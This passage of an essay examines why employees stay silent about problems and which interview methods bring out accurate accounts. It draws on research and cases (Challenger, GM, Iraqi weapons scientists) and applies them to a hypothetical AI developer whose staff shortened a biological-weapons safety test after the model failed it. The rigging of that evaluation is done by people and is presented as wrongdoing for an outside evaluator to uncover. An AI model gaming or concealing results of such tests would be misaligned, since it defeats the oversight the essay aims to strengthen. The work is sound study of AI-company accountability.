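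Some employees may find an outsider easier to talk to. Homewood and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they haven't shared with upper management. An employee who is loyal to the company but has given up on her manager could see the reviewer as a way to get the problem fixed.

People who have covered for their company can also change course. *Investigating the moral compensatory effect of unethical pro-organizational behavior on ethical voice* found that employees who reported doing more unethical things to benefit their organisation were also more likely to speak up about ethical problems at work. The paper interprets this as an attempt to make amends. If that is right, Ines could give the evaluator her tidy version in June and ask to correct it in July.

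## Why do many people know and nobody say?

Loyalty to Paul might explain why Ines keeps quiet, but by June she may not be the only one who knows about the fifty questions. Other engineers could have noticed two test runs in one week, and some of them may not like Paul. If 100 people know about a problem, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling someone who could act on it, the chance that all stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. When that many people keep quiet, they probably aren't deciding independently.

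### Dangerous or useless

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about problems. Employees stay silent because they share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing.

Morrison and Milliken trace the beliefs to managers in *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper. Managers who feel threatened by criticism, or who assume that employees only look after themselves, tend to avoid asking for bad news and to react badly when they get it. Employees then talk to each other about what they have seen. If somebody objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the objection was the reason. As the story spreads, people who have never had a bad experience become cautious too. Executives hear no objections and may take this for agreement.

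That was a theory, and the same researchers went on to ask employees about it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time while studying for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The topic they most often avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or superior. They gave these reasons, often more than one each:

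| What they feared or expected | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| That it would make no difference | 25% |
| Losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming somebody else | 20% |

The first and fourth rows differ by only three people, so the order means little. But much of what these employees feared was losing their colleagues' good opinion, and a law against dismissing whistleblowers can't prevent that.

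Of the 34 interviewees who had felt uncomfortable raising a problem, 26 thought that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Milliken and colleagues counted such an answer only if the interviewee gave some evidence, such as a co-worker's private remark. But the sample was 40 students in four classes at one university, so it can't show how common silence is elsewhere, and a single occasion was enough to include someone in the 34.

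Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for rules about speaking up that people follow without thinking about them. They began with interviews at a large multinational technology company. Edmondson puts the number at more than 230 employees, from all levels, in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. Detert and Edmondson identified five rules:

- Don't criticise something the boss may feel attached to.
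- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

Employees applied such rules even to helpful suggestions that a manager might have welcomed. In follow-up surveys, Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs were common and helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known factors.

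Ines would break most of these rules at once if she told a review meeting that Paul had gutted the test. If she follows them out of habit, she may never have decided to keep quiet. If someone asked her in June why she didn't report the first run, she could truthfully answer that it hadn't occurred to her.

An insider who kept quiet because she thought nobody would act may talk freely to an investigator who can act. But if she kept quiet out of fear, she has at least as much to fear as before, because the interview records her name with what she says.

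### When nobody sees the whole problem

Fear and futility can silence only people who know something is wrong. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how a disaster can build among people who don't think they have anything to report.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The design didn't allow for hot gas to damage these rings, but engineers had found such damage on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and approved the next flight. After several rounds, they were comparing new damage with damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

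She also found that NASA and its contractors divided their work in a way that kept knowledge from spreading, which she called structural secrecy. The engineers who worked on the joint knew its history in detail, while each level of management above them saw a shorter summary. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because of the cold. Their managers overruled them during a teleconference with NASA staff. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

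These engineers did speak up, so Challenger isn't simply a case of silence. But if an investigator had asked about the boosters a month earlier, an engineer could have sincerely said that the damage was within accepted limits, and a senior official could have sincerely said that nobody had raised a serious concern.

An investigator can miss part of a problem even when nobody lies. If understanding the problem takes four facts, each known to a different person, and each person has a 70% chance of mentioning theirs in an interview, the investigator hears all four only 24% of the time.

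### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors took more than ten years to recall cars in which the ignition key could slip out of position while driving. The engine then stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. In 2014 GM acknowledged at least 13 deaths from the defect, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) puts the number of deaths attributed to it by the summer of 2015 at more than 100.

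GM's board hired the law firm Jenner & Block in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. Anton Valukas, a former US Attorney, led the inquiry. His team conducted over 350 interviews with more than 230 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM commissioned the inquiry itself, as OpenAI did with WilmerHale's, but outsiders can read the 315-page GM report.

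That July, Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a Senate subcommittee who had known what:

| Who | What they knew | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers reviewing the Chevrolet Cobalt, 2004–05 | The key slipped and the car stalled | The airbags would then fail |
| Staff looking into crashes, from 2007 | Airbags were failing to inflate | The connection with the switch |
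| Staff on the same problem, by 2011 | The switch might be to blame | An engineer had changed it in 2006 |

A GM engineer approved an ignition switch that fell well below the company's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version but kept the same part number. Colleagues spent years wondering why cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records. When they asked him, he said he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a lawyer who was suing GM took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. People outside the company had linked the airbag failures to the switch in 2007, about four years before GM's staff began to suspect a connection.

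Jennings and Trautman add that the engineer denied in a 2013 deposition that he had authorised the change. Emails contradict him, so his statement was false, though not necessarily a lie. He had asked a safety committee in 2005 to change the switch, and it refused. After GM dismissed him he said, "I didn't lie, cheat, or steal."

One GM committee included engineers responsible for different vehicle systems, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one affected another, according to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. This didn't work for the switch, because the engineers themselves didn't understand what a stall did to the airbags. The switch went through so many committees that Valukas couldn't identify who had made the decisions, as Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports. Staff told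 him about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing about it, and the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people.

Several employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. The inquiry found no such order. The report compares the belief to an urban myth that employees had passed on for years. Morrison and Milliken think silence spreads in much the same way.

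Valukas found a pattern of incompetence and neglect, but not a cover-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. Jennings and Trautman are wary of such conclusions, since lawyers hired by a company facing lawsuits have reasons to avoid harsher findings. Valukas also had no access to employees of Delphi, a major parts supplier, as Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2014) reported. In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its safety regulator, among other things, and the company forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Valukas and the prosecutors could both be partly right, because years of honest confusion may have preceded a shorter period in which some staff understood the danger and GM didn't tell the regulator.

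### From silence to misleading testimony

An employee who says nothing before an inquiry has no investigator to mislead yet, but her silence makes it more likely that the eventual investigator will get a false picture.

One reason is that silence leaves few records. Advisor Perspectives' *The Four Bureaucratic Horsemen of GM's Apocalypse* (2014) notes that missing minutes made it hard to reconstruct what was said at GM's meetings, or even who attended. Valukas checked witnesses' accounts against more than 41 million documents, but he had no notes to check when nobody had taken any. Without notes, it is hard to catch someone lying about a meeting or to correct an honest person who misremembers it.

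Colleagues may also have settled on a shared version of events. For 11 years GM's engineers, safety investigators and lawyers treated the switch as a "customer satisfaction" problem. In their interviews, staff still said that stalling wasn't a safety issue, because a driver could steer to the side of the road, according to a passage of the report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. They had believed this for years and could repeat it sincerely. If 20 witnesses learned an explanation in the same meetings, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one witness's account, although investigators often take agreement as a sign of truth.

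Finally, an honest answer may expose the earlier silence. If the evaluator asks Ines in June when she first doubted the test, answering "in March" could prompt the evaluator to ask why she told nobody except Paul. She can avoid that question by saying "some concerns came up during the spring". The longer she has waited, the more embarrassing the accurate date becomes. This is an inference, since none of the studies above followed silent employees into a later investigation. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed readily admitted their silence, but they had been promised confidentiality and nobody was looking for someone to blame.

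### What AI company insiders say

AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has surveyed insiders about what would happen if they had a concern. Its founder, Karl Koch, described interim results in August 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network and directly to individuals, and later called publicly for responses.

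Koch said that 55% of respondents worked at companies that claim to have an internal whistleblowing policy but didn't know it existed or where to find it. Most had received no whistleblowing training. Roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. All doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it, which is Morrison and Milliken's second belief. Koch paraphrased one respondent as expecting a report through official channels to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

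Uncertainty about what counts as serious may matter most. ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, which draws lessons from the GM report for company lawyers, observes that junior lawyers tend to stick to the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem. Someone who studies a new kind of AI system will rarely be that sure a problem exists.

The survey can't show how common these views are. Koch gave the results as percentages, and their precision depends on how many people answered. If AIWI had chosen respondents at random, a result of 55% would be compatible with a true figure from about 34% to 74% if 20 people answered, or about 48% to 62% if 200 did. But AIWI didn't choose them at random, and the bias could go either way. People in touch with a whistleblowing group may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, but they may also be more likely to have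 looked for the policy, in which case more than 55% of staff would be unaware of it. AIWI collected no names or contact details, which protects respondents but makes it hard to confirm that everyone who answered the public call was an insider.

Employees can also speak up without knowing about a whistleblowing policy. Ines, for example, could tell her manager's manager about the fifty questions.

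### Does open argument count against silence?

Many people at AI developers criticise their industry openly. One signatory of Right to Warn, a 2024 letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks, was a current Google DeepMind researcher who used his own name. It is hard to imagine a GM engineer doing that over an ignition switch. So it must be wrong that AI company staff are simply too frightened to disagree with their employers.

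But people who argue about one subject can be silent about another. Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed could talk about their own projects but not about wider problems in the organisation. At an AI developer, employees may be able to talk about wider problems but not about their own projects. Ines can write on an internal forum that the whole industry underestimates biological weapons, and forty colleagues will agree with her, since she is accusing nobody in particular. It is harder for her to write that Paul, who sits nearby, removed the fifty hardest questions on 3 March.

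Official encouragement isn't always enough either. In 2004 a GM vice-president told employees to "stand in front of the train" and to pass any problem they couldn't stop to someone who could (Jennings and Trautman), but the recall came ten years later. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, measured unspoken rules about speaking up in four organisations and found that members of the same team didn't tend to share them. He concluded that the workplace has little effect on these beliefs, which people may have learned from earlier dealings with authority. If so, a new employee might bring them even to a very open company. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with Morrison and Milliken's idea that colleagues teach each other to be silent, although both could be true of different beliefs.

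Education and high pay may not make employees much more likely to speak up either. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of research by Detert, Burris and Harrison, reports that among 439 full-time employees the tendency to withhold information didn't differ by education or income.

Open argument also does little when knowledge is divided, because people can only argue about what they know. On the same podcast, the host, Nathan Labenz, recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company had a very open culture but restricted key information to those who needed it. Labenz also described a former OpenAI employee's account that people there cared about safety but often couldn't tell the person at the next desk what they were working on. Companies have good reasons for such secrecy, including the risk of theft, but it may leave each employee knowing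 only part of what the company is doing.

AI insiders who disclose something specific often do so anonymously. AIWI documented six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies, all of whom had first tried internal channels. It also found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders went anonymously to journalists. In one of these cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and emails to identify who could have leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate the cases. If the OpenAI case was reported accurately, staff who heard about it had a new reason to think speaking out is dangerous.

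The habit of arguing in writing may still help investigators. If Ines's colleagues discussed the biological weapons test on an internal forum in March, the thread has names and dates, and an evaluator allowed to read it can see who had doubts at the time. Valukas had no such record of the safety meetings where nobody took notes.

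## Which interview practices bring out accurate accounts?

When an evaluator interviews Ines in June, she might be frightened, loyal to Paul or mistaken about what happened in March, or she might be ready to tell the whole truth. The evaluator has perhaps an hour with her, and many people in that position would watch her face to judge whether she is lying.

### Watching for signs of lying

People are hardly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people judged statements in real time, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, which is slightly worse than chance.

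Interviewers who relied on their ability to spot lies would mostly suspect honest people. Suppose 100 engineers are interviewed and ten of them lie. An interviewer of average ability would suspect about five of the liars and 35 of the 90 honest engineers, so seven out of eight suspects would be honest. Experience doesn't seem to help, since detectives and judges score no better than students.

Liars behave slightly differently from truthful people. Across 88 behaviours that people might take for signs of lying, the median difference is only *d* = 0.10, where *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen liar would show more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen truthful person about 53% of the time. Averting the eyes isn't a sign of lying, although people all over the world believe it is.

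*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people detect lies poorly more because there are hardly any good signs of lying than because they look for the wrong ones. It also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so an engineer who stumbles while explaining somebody else's test may be taken for a liar. The shortage of good signs suggests that interviewers would gain more from asking questions that liars and truthful people answer differently than from learning to read faces.

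### Pressing for an answer

The best-known argument against the common idea that reluctant witnesses need pressure is in the Méndez Principles, the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021). They are named after Juan Méndez, a former UN investigator of torture, who with Mark Thomson chaired the group of experts that produced them. They are formally addressed to police, soldiers, intelligence officers and other officials, not to law firms or private evaluators. Much of the document concerns arrest, detention and violence, which have no counterpart in company interviews, but its account of how pressure works applies there too.

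Pressure at first makes people resist, including some who would otherwise have answered. If it continues, they may start saying whatever seems likely to end it. The interviewer then gets an answer, usually the expected one, but cannot tell whether it is true. Interviewers who are already convinced of someone's guilt make this worse because they tend to ask leading questions and interpret what they hear as confirmation. The Méndez Principles report that subtler tactics, such as presenting false evidence or hinting at leniency, also produce incorrect information and more false confessions.

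Suppose a lawyer tells Ines that everyone else has admitted Paul wanted to rig the test, and that the company will remember who helped. Ines knows what Paul told her to do, but not why. She can end the interview by agreeing, and the lawyer will leave with her confirmation of a motive she knew nothing about.

Pressing people to answer questions they can't answer may also change what they remember. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) reviews laboratory experiments on this problem. People who have to make up a detail may later recall it as something that happened. An interviewer should therefore accept "I don't know" the first time and return to the subject later with a different question or a document.

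Investigators should still have the power to compel answers. Sutskever and Murati had to testify about Altman, and both gave damaging evidence. A subpoena requires witnesses to answer, but not to give any particular answer. Compulsion becomes dangerous when witnesses can tell which answer the questioner wants and will suffer for giving another.

### Helping a willing witness remember

Many insiders want to help but have forgotten a good deal. Psychologists developed the cognitive interview for witnesses like these. The interviewer first asks the witness to picture the scene again, including where they were and what they were thinking. The witness then describes everything they remember, even fragments that seem unimportant, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt. Afterwards the witness goes through the events again, perhaps backwards or from where somebody else was standing, and the interviewer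 asks about details in the order the witness mentioned them.

Cognitive interviews produce much more information than ordinary ones. *The cognitive interview*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found a *d* of 0.87 for correct details. This means a random person given the cognitive interview would recall more correct details than a random person given the ordinary one about 73% of the time. Errors also increased, but by less (*d* = 0.28), so the share of details that were correct was nearly the same, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones. At those rates, an ordinary interview that brought out 50 details would give an investigator about 41 correct details and nine wrong ones. A cognitive interview that brought out 80 would give about 68 correct details and twelve wrong ones, so the investigator would have three more false leads.

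Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, repeated the analysis with 25 years of research and again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors, with no increase in invented details. The method would suit a GM engineer trying to remember who attended a meeting where nobody took notes, but it won't help much with a witness who remembers and doesn't want to talk.

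Rapport might help with that second kind of witness. The Méndez Principles describe it as a working relationship based on trust and respect, in which the interviewer listens, explains what will happen and leaves the interviewee some control over what to say. It goes together with open questions, which begin with words like "tell me" or "describe" and are less likely to suggest answers. Narrower questions about who, what and where come afterwards, to fill the gaps.

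The evidence for rapport is harder to summarise than the evidence for the cognitive interview. Researchers have studied rapport with adults, including terrorism suspects, but no meta-analysis seems to give a single figure for adults. *Meta-analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children's disclosures* pooled nine studies of rapport and 23 of question types, but all of them involved children, who differ from software engineers in most relevant ways. The case for open questions doesn't depend only on those studies. If an evaluator asks Ines "Why did you shorten the test?", she learns that the evaluator believes she shortened it, and her answer will be partly a reply to that belief.

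Rapport can also mislead the employee into thinking that a warm, attentive company lawyer is on her side. The Upjohn warning is meant to prevent this misunderstanding.

### Holding evidence back

Strategic use of evidence is a method for interviewing witnesses who may be hiding something. A truthful person usually tells the story as it happened, whereas a liar tries to avoid or deny whatever the interviewer might not know about. The interviewer therefore asks for the witness's account before showing the evidence, because a liar who sees the evidence first can build a story around it.

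The interviewer therefore begins by listing the evidence and thinking of every innocent explanation for it. The interviewer then asks for a free account, followed by questions that would bring out those explanations without revealing the evidence. The interviewer discloses the evidence only after these questions, preferably bit by bit and from vague to specific, and asks the interviewee to explain any discrepancy.

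In an early Swedish experiment, police recruits trained in the method judged about 85% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) supports the general idea, finding that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. But the review advises considerable caution about the size of some effects because of signs that small studies had inflated them. The 85% accuracy in the Swedish experiment is probably near the upper limit of what to expect.

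Interviewers also sometimes show evidence to convince a silent person that there is no point in holding out. Kelly, Parker and colleagues reviewed the research on police interviews and found no support for this tactic, which they think is likely to increase resistance. They found that disclosing evidence gradually worked best, both for judging credibility and for getting information. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* adds that overwhelming people with evidence early makes it easier for them to deceive the interviewer and often leads to unreliable statements.

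Strategic use of evidence catches fewer lies when the witness has had good advice, mostly because she tells fewer. An employee's lawyer will tell her to assume that the interviewer has read the logs, so she won't contradict them. In the earlier calculation about Ines's shares, telling the truth became her better choice once the chance of exposure rose above about a third. For most inquiries an accurate account is more useful than an exposed lie, so it makes sense to tell the witness that there are records but not what is in them. This is also honest, as the Méndez Principles require. They rule out misrepresentation and partial truths by the interviewer, so an evaluator who has read the logs shouldn't pretend to know nothing.

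### Asking for details that can be checked

Liars need details to be convincing, but any detail that someone can check could expose the lie. In the verifiability approach, the interviewer warns the interviewee that someone will check their account, and asks for evidence such as messages, documents and the names of people who were present. Truthful people should be able to provide more of this evidence than liars.

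On average, truthful people give more checkable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found a *d* of 0.49 across 28 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. *The verifiability approach* (2021) found a similar effect of 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 people, and reported that the effect depended on whether interviewers gave the advance announcement. A *d* of 0.49 means that a random truthful person would give more checkable details than a random liar about 64% of the time. That is useful for comparing groups, but of little use to an investigator judging a single person.

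Counting all the details in a statement works about as well (*d* = 0.55), according to *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021). But practitioners have told the researchers that an interviewer can't count details while questioning someone, and nobody can say how many details an honest person should give.

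The effect was also smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, which every insider in a serious inquiry has. And a true story may contain almost nothing to check, as with Paul and Ines's conversation at her desk. Asking for checkable details works better as a way to find evidence. If Ines mentions that she texted a friend that evening to complain, the evaluator can ask to see the message.

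### Students, suspects and people with lawyers

In a typical experiment on these methods, some students take an object from an office and others don't, and then they all answer questions for a few minutes. They know exactly what happened, have had little time to prepare, and face no serious consequences if the interviewer thinks they are lying. Most of the field research concerns police suspects. Both groups differ from a highly paid engineer who has spent two hours with a lawyer and has to describe a decision that several people made over several days.

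The cognitive interview is probably least affected by this, because engineers forget things much as students do. Strategic use of evidence and the verifiability approach depend on liars making mistakes, which preparation is meant to prevent. An engineer's lawyer can review the likely documents with her beforehand and advise her to answer only what the interviewer asks. She may then give short, true answers and volunteer nothing, and neither method helps much with that. Open questions should help more, since "Tell me everything that happened to this test in March" is difficult to answer both briefly and truthfully. No experiment seems to have tested these methods with well-advised professionals, so the effect sizes above are at best a rough guide to an inquiry at an AI developer.

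### The Iraqi weapons scientists

Who else is in the room may matter as much as the questions. United Nations weapons inspectors faced this problem in Iraq in the months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. To find out whether Iraq still had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, they wanted to interview scientists who had worked on them. A Security Council resolution entitled the inspectors to do this in private, but Iraqi government officials, whom the inspectors called minders, often sat in, and many scientists said they wanted the minders there.

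UNMOVIC, the UN commission led by Hans Blix, inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In January 2003, UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that UNMOVIC had asked 13 people for private interviews and held none. The two most recent people had insisted on having a witness. The Iraqi government agreed to private interviews in February under UN pressure, but according to Reuters, UNMOVIC had held only three without a tape recorder by 18 February. Between January and March it held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

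The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looked for nuclear weapons, did better. It interviewed 17 people. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that they first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, but later agreed to be alone with the inspectors if the conversation was taped. Two eventually agreed to talk in private without a tape. The agency still found most of the interviews significantly helpful.

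A scientist who won't talk without a minder seems to be hiding something, and British intelligence already thought Iraq was. In January 2003 John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that assessed intelligence for the prime minister, wrote that interviews had the potential to "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story", according to the Iraq Inquiry. He took it for granted that Iraq had a cover story, but after the invasion searchers found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The American WMD Commission concluded that intelligence analysts had sincerely believed their reports on Iraq's weapons and "were simply wrong".

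The Iraqi scientists' refusals to be interviewed without a witness or a tape were weak evidence of weapons, because the scientists had a reason to refuse in either case. If Iraq had weapons, they were afraid of revealing them. If it had none, they were still afraid that a violent government might suspect them of disloyalty, and a witness or a tape could prove that they had said nothing disloyal. If, to use invented numbers, a scientist would insist on a witness 80% of the time when there were weapons and 70% of the time when there weren't, one refusal should raise an analyst's estimate that Iraq had weapons from 50% to about 53%.

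Forty refusals are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because all forty scientists lived under the same government and feared it for the same reasons. An analyst who treated the refusals as independent would go from 50% to over 99%. An analyst could make a similar mistake at a company where a lawyer has advised every employee to say as little as possible.

The scientists' answers could mislead as well. According to passages published in *Time* from a CIA review of what went wrong, Iraq's leaders panicked at the first inspections, secretly destroyed much of what they hadn't declared and got rid of the evidence. A scientist who said years later that the material was gone and that there were no papers to prove it could have been telling the truth, but he would have sounded like a liar. In the published passages, the CIA admits that Iraq's genuine steps towards openness "seemed to confirm"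 that it was good at hiding things.

In a speech to the UN, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented one of these steps as proof of obstruction. He played an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. A later Pentagon study, described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misunderstood the conversation, and that Iraq's attempts to cooperate sometimes backfired because of its record.

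Iraq had earned some of this distrust by lying to inspectors for years. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Cheater's Dilemma* that this left its leaders with a problem, because more revelations were unlikely to get sanctions lifted and continued denial wouldn't either. In a talk on the same research, Braut-Hegghammer adds that new admissions of past deception would have strengthened the case for war. The talk also says that the regime had more trouble getting its subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. So an inspector who met an unhelpful official couldn't be sure that the official was following orders.

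According to PBS's *Findings of the U.N. Weapons Inspectors in Iraq*, Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq, and that he intended to request some abroad. In a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA inspector doubted that this would have worked, because the scientists would have left their families behind in Iraq. He thought it more useful for inspectors to improve their interviewing, even with officials in the room.

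Engineers at an AI developer who talk to investigators risk their jobs and friendships, not their lives. But an engineer who asks for the company's lawyer to sit in may also want proof that she was loyal. Holding the interview in a hotel won't reassure her if she still owns company shares and has to go back to her manager.

### Setting up the interview

A lawyer or tape recorder can protect or frighten a witness, depending on who controls it. The Méndez Principles recommend recording the whole interview and describe the interviewee's own lawyer as a safeguard against misunderstandings and unfair questions. Inspectors in Iraq, however, thought recorders inhibited people. A company's lawyer is closer to a minder than to an interviewee's own lawyer. An evaluator who can negotiate terms should ask for interviews without managers or company counsel, allow each employee to bring their own lawyer,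 and keep the recording outside the company. If the company insists on having a representative present, the evaluator should note this in the report.

A recording also lets a report's readers see which answers came after a pointed question and which were volunteered, as they can in Sutskever's transcript. A lawyer's summary usually omits this. If recording would make an employee too nervous to talk, a second interviewer can take full notes and let the employee correct them. If people won't attach their names to anything, an anonymous survey may be a better start.

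Group sessions are a poor way to collect first accounts, though companies like them because they take less time. After one engineer has said that the questions were faulty, the others may repeat it out of politeness, or may come to remember it. Psychologists call the second problem the misinformation effect, and *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reviews experiments on it going back to 1975. Disagreeing is even harder when managers are in the room. But a joint session can be useful later. In one line of research, pairs first wrote separate statements and then one together. Pairs who had really carried out a task together added checkable details in the joint statement, unlike pairs who were lying about it.

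Speed matters for the same reasons, since memories fade and colleagues talk to each other. An investigator who can't interview everybody in the first week can ask each person to write down what they remember before discussing it with anyone. Psychologists have developed a written version of the cognitive interview for this purpose, and it also brings out more correct details, along with some additional errors.

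Companies often ask for the questions in advance. This is reasonable when an answer depends on figures that people would have to look up, such as how many questions a test contains. It does more harm when the subject is who said what to whom, because the employee's first account will then be a prepared one, possibly worked out with a lawyer or the colleague it concerns. The evaluator can send a list of topics and documents a few days ahead and save the questions about conversations for the interview.

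### Three engineers and a shortened test

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether the developer shortened its biological weapons test before the release, and if so, why. She has the test logs, which show 200 questions on 3 March, when the model failed, and 150 on 5 March, when it passed. They also show that somebody using Ines's account edited the question list on 4 March.

So she knows the test got shorter and doesn't need anyone to confess it, but she still has to find out who decided to shorten it and why. Before the interviews, she writes down the explanations she can think of: the fifty questions may have been faulty, there may have been a launch date to meet, the full test may have taken too long to run, or the log may be wrong.

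She interviews three engineers on the same morning, one after another, to leave them little time to compare answers.

| Time | Engineer | Opening request |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Ruth, who maintains the system that runs the tests | "Describe what happens between a request for a test and the result." |
| 10.15 | Owen, who wrote up the results for the release | "Tell me how you put together the section on biological weapons." |
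| 11.30 | Ines, who was responsible for the test | "Tell me everything you remember about this test, from the first run to the release." |

Ruth and Owen go first because they have less to defend and because their answers will help the evaluator question Ines. Ruth can explain whether the log could be wrong. Owen can say who told him the model had passed, and whether he knew of an earlier failure. But one of them might message Ines before half past eleven. If the evaluator thought that likely, she could ask a colleague to interview Ines at nine.

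The evaluator tells all three that she has read some of the test records and wants to hear their accounts before discussing the records. She doesn't mention the fifty questions. When Ines has finished, the evaluator asks what changed in the test during those weeks, and then how the team usually deals with a faulty question. If there was an innocent reason, both questions give Ines a chance to mention it before she knows she needs one.

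Ines might say, "We refined the question set before the final run." The evaluator asks what refining involved, who chose the questions and how they told her. If Ines is still vague, the evaluator says that the records show a run before 5 March. If that doesn't help, she shows Ines the two lists and asks her to explain the difference. She doesn't ask whether Paul told Ines to cheat, because he never used that word and Ines could truthfully answer no.

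If Ines insists there was only one run, she contradicts the log, so either she or the log is wrong. She may be lying, or she may have looked at a dashboard that showed only the second result, which the evaluator can check with Ruth. But if Ines says Paul came to her desk and she warned him, the evaluator asks who was sitting nearby and whether she mentioned it to anyone at the time.

The evaluator sees Paul that afternoon and starts with an equally open question. That evening she sends each person a summary of only their own account and asks them to correct it within a week, add anything they have remembered and attach any documents they mentioned. This lets Ines change her story without asking for another meeting. The evaluator wanted the first accounts in person because the company's lawyers will probably read the written replies before she does.

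Paul says the fifty questions were faulty. The evaluator can test this without deciding whether he is honest. She mixes the fifty with fifty of the hardest questions left in the test, and asks two biologists from outside the company to mark the faulty ones without telling them which set each question came from. She also checks whether anyone complained about the fifty before 3 March, and has the released model take the full test again.

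Suppose the biologists find four faulty questions among the fifty that Paul removed and five among the fifty he kept, and the model still fails the full test with those nine left out. The evaluator still won't know whether Paul believed what he told her, but she can report that the developer shortened the test after a failure, that faulty questions don't explain the better result, and that the released model doesn't pass the original test.

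## Do anonymity, rewards and leniency bring out the truth?

Good questions can help Ines remember and make a lie harder to sustain, but they don't change what she could lose by telling the truth. Companies and governments can reduce or offset that loss by concealing who said what, paying people who come forward, or forgiving them for their own part in the wrongdoing. They can also punish lying. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from outside AI.

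### Concealing who spoke

An anonymous hotline doesn't record Ines's name, but the details she reports may identify her. Only she and Paul took part in the conversation at her desk, so if a description of it reaches him, he will know who sent it. Even a vague report can reveal who she is once somebody acts on it. If an evaluator talks to three engineers on Monday and asks on Tuesday for the logs from the first week of March, Paul can guess what one of them said.

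*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a wrongdoer, a witness and an investigator. The wrongdoer threatens to punish the witness if the investigator intervenes. If the investigator intervenes whenever there is a report and never otherwise, every intervention proves that the witness talked, so the threat works well. The investigator does better by tying interventions less closely to reports. For example, an evaluator who receives a report about the first week of March could request that week's logs along with logs from several weeks chosen at random.

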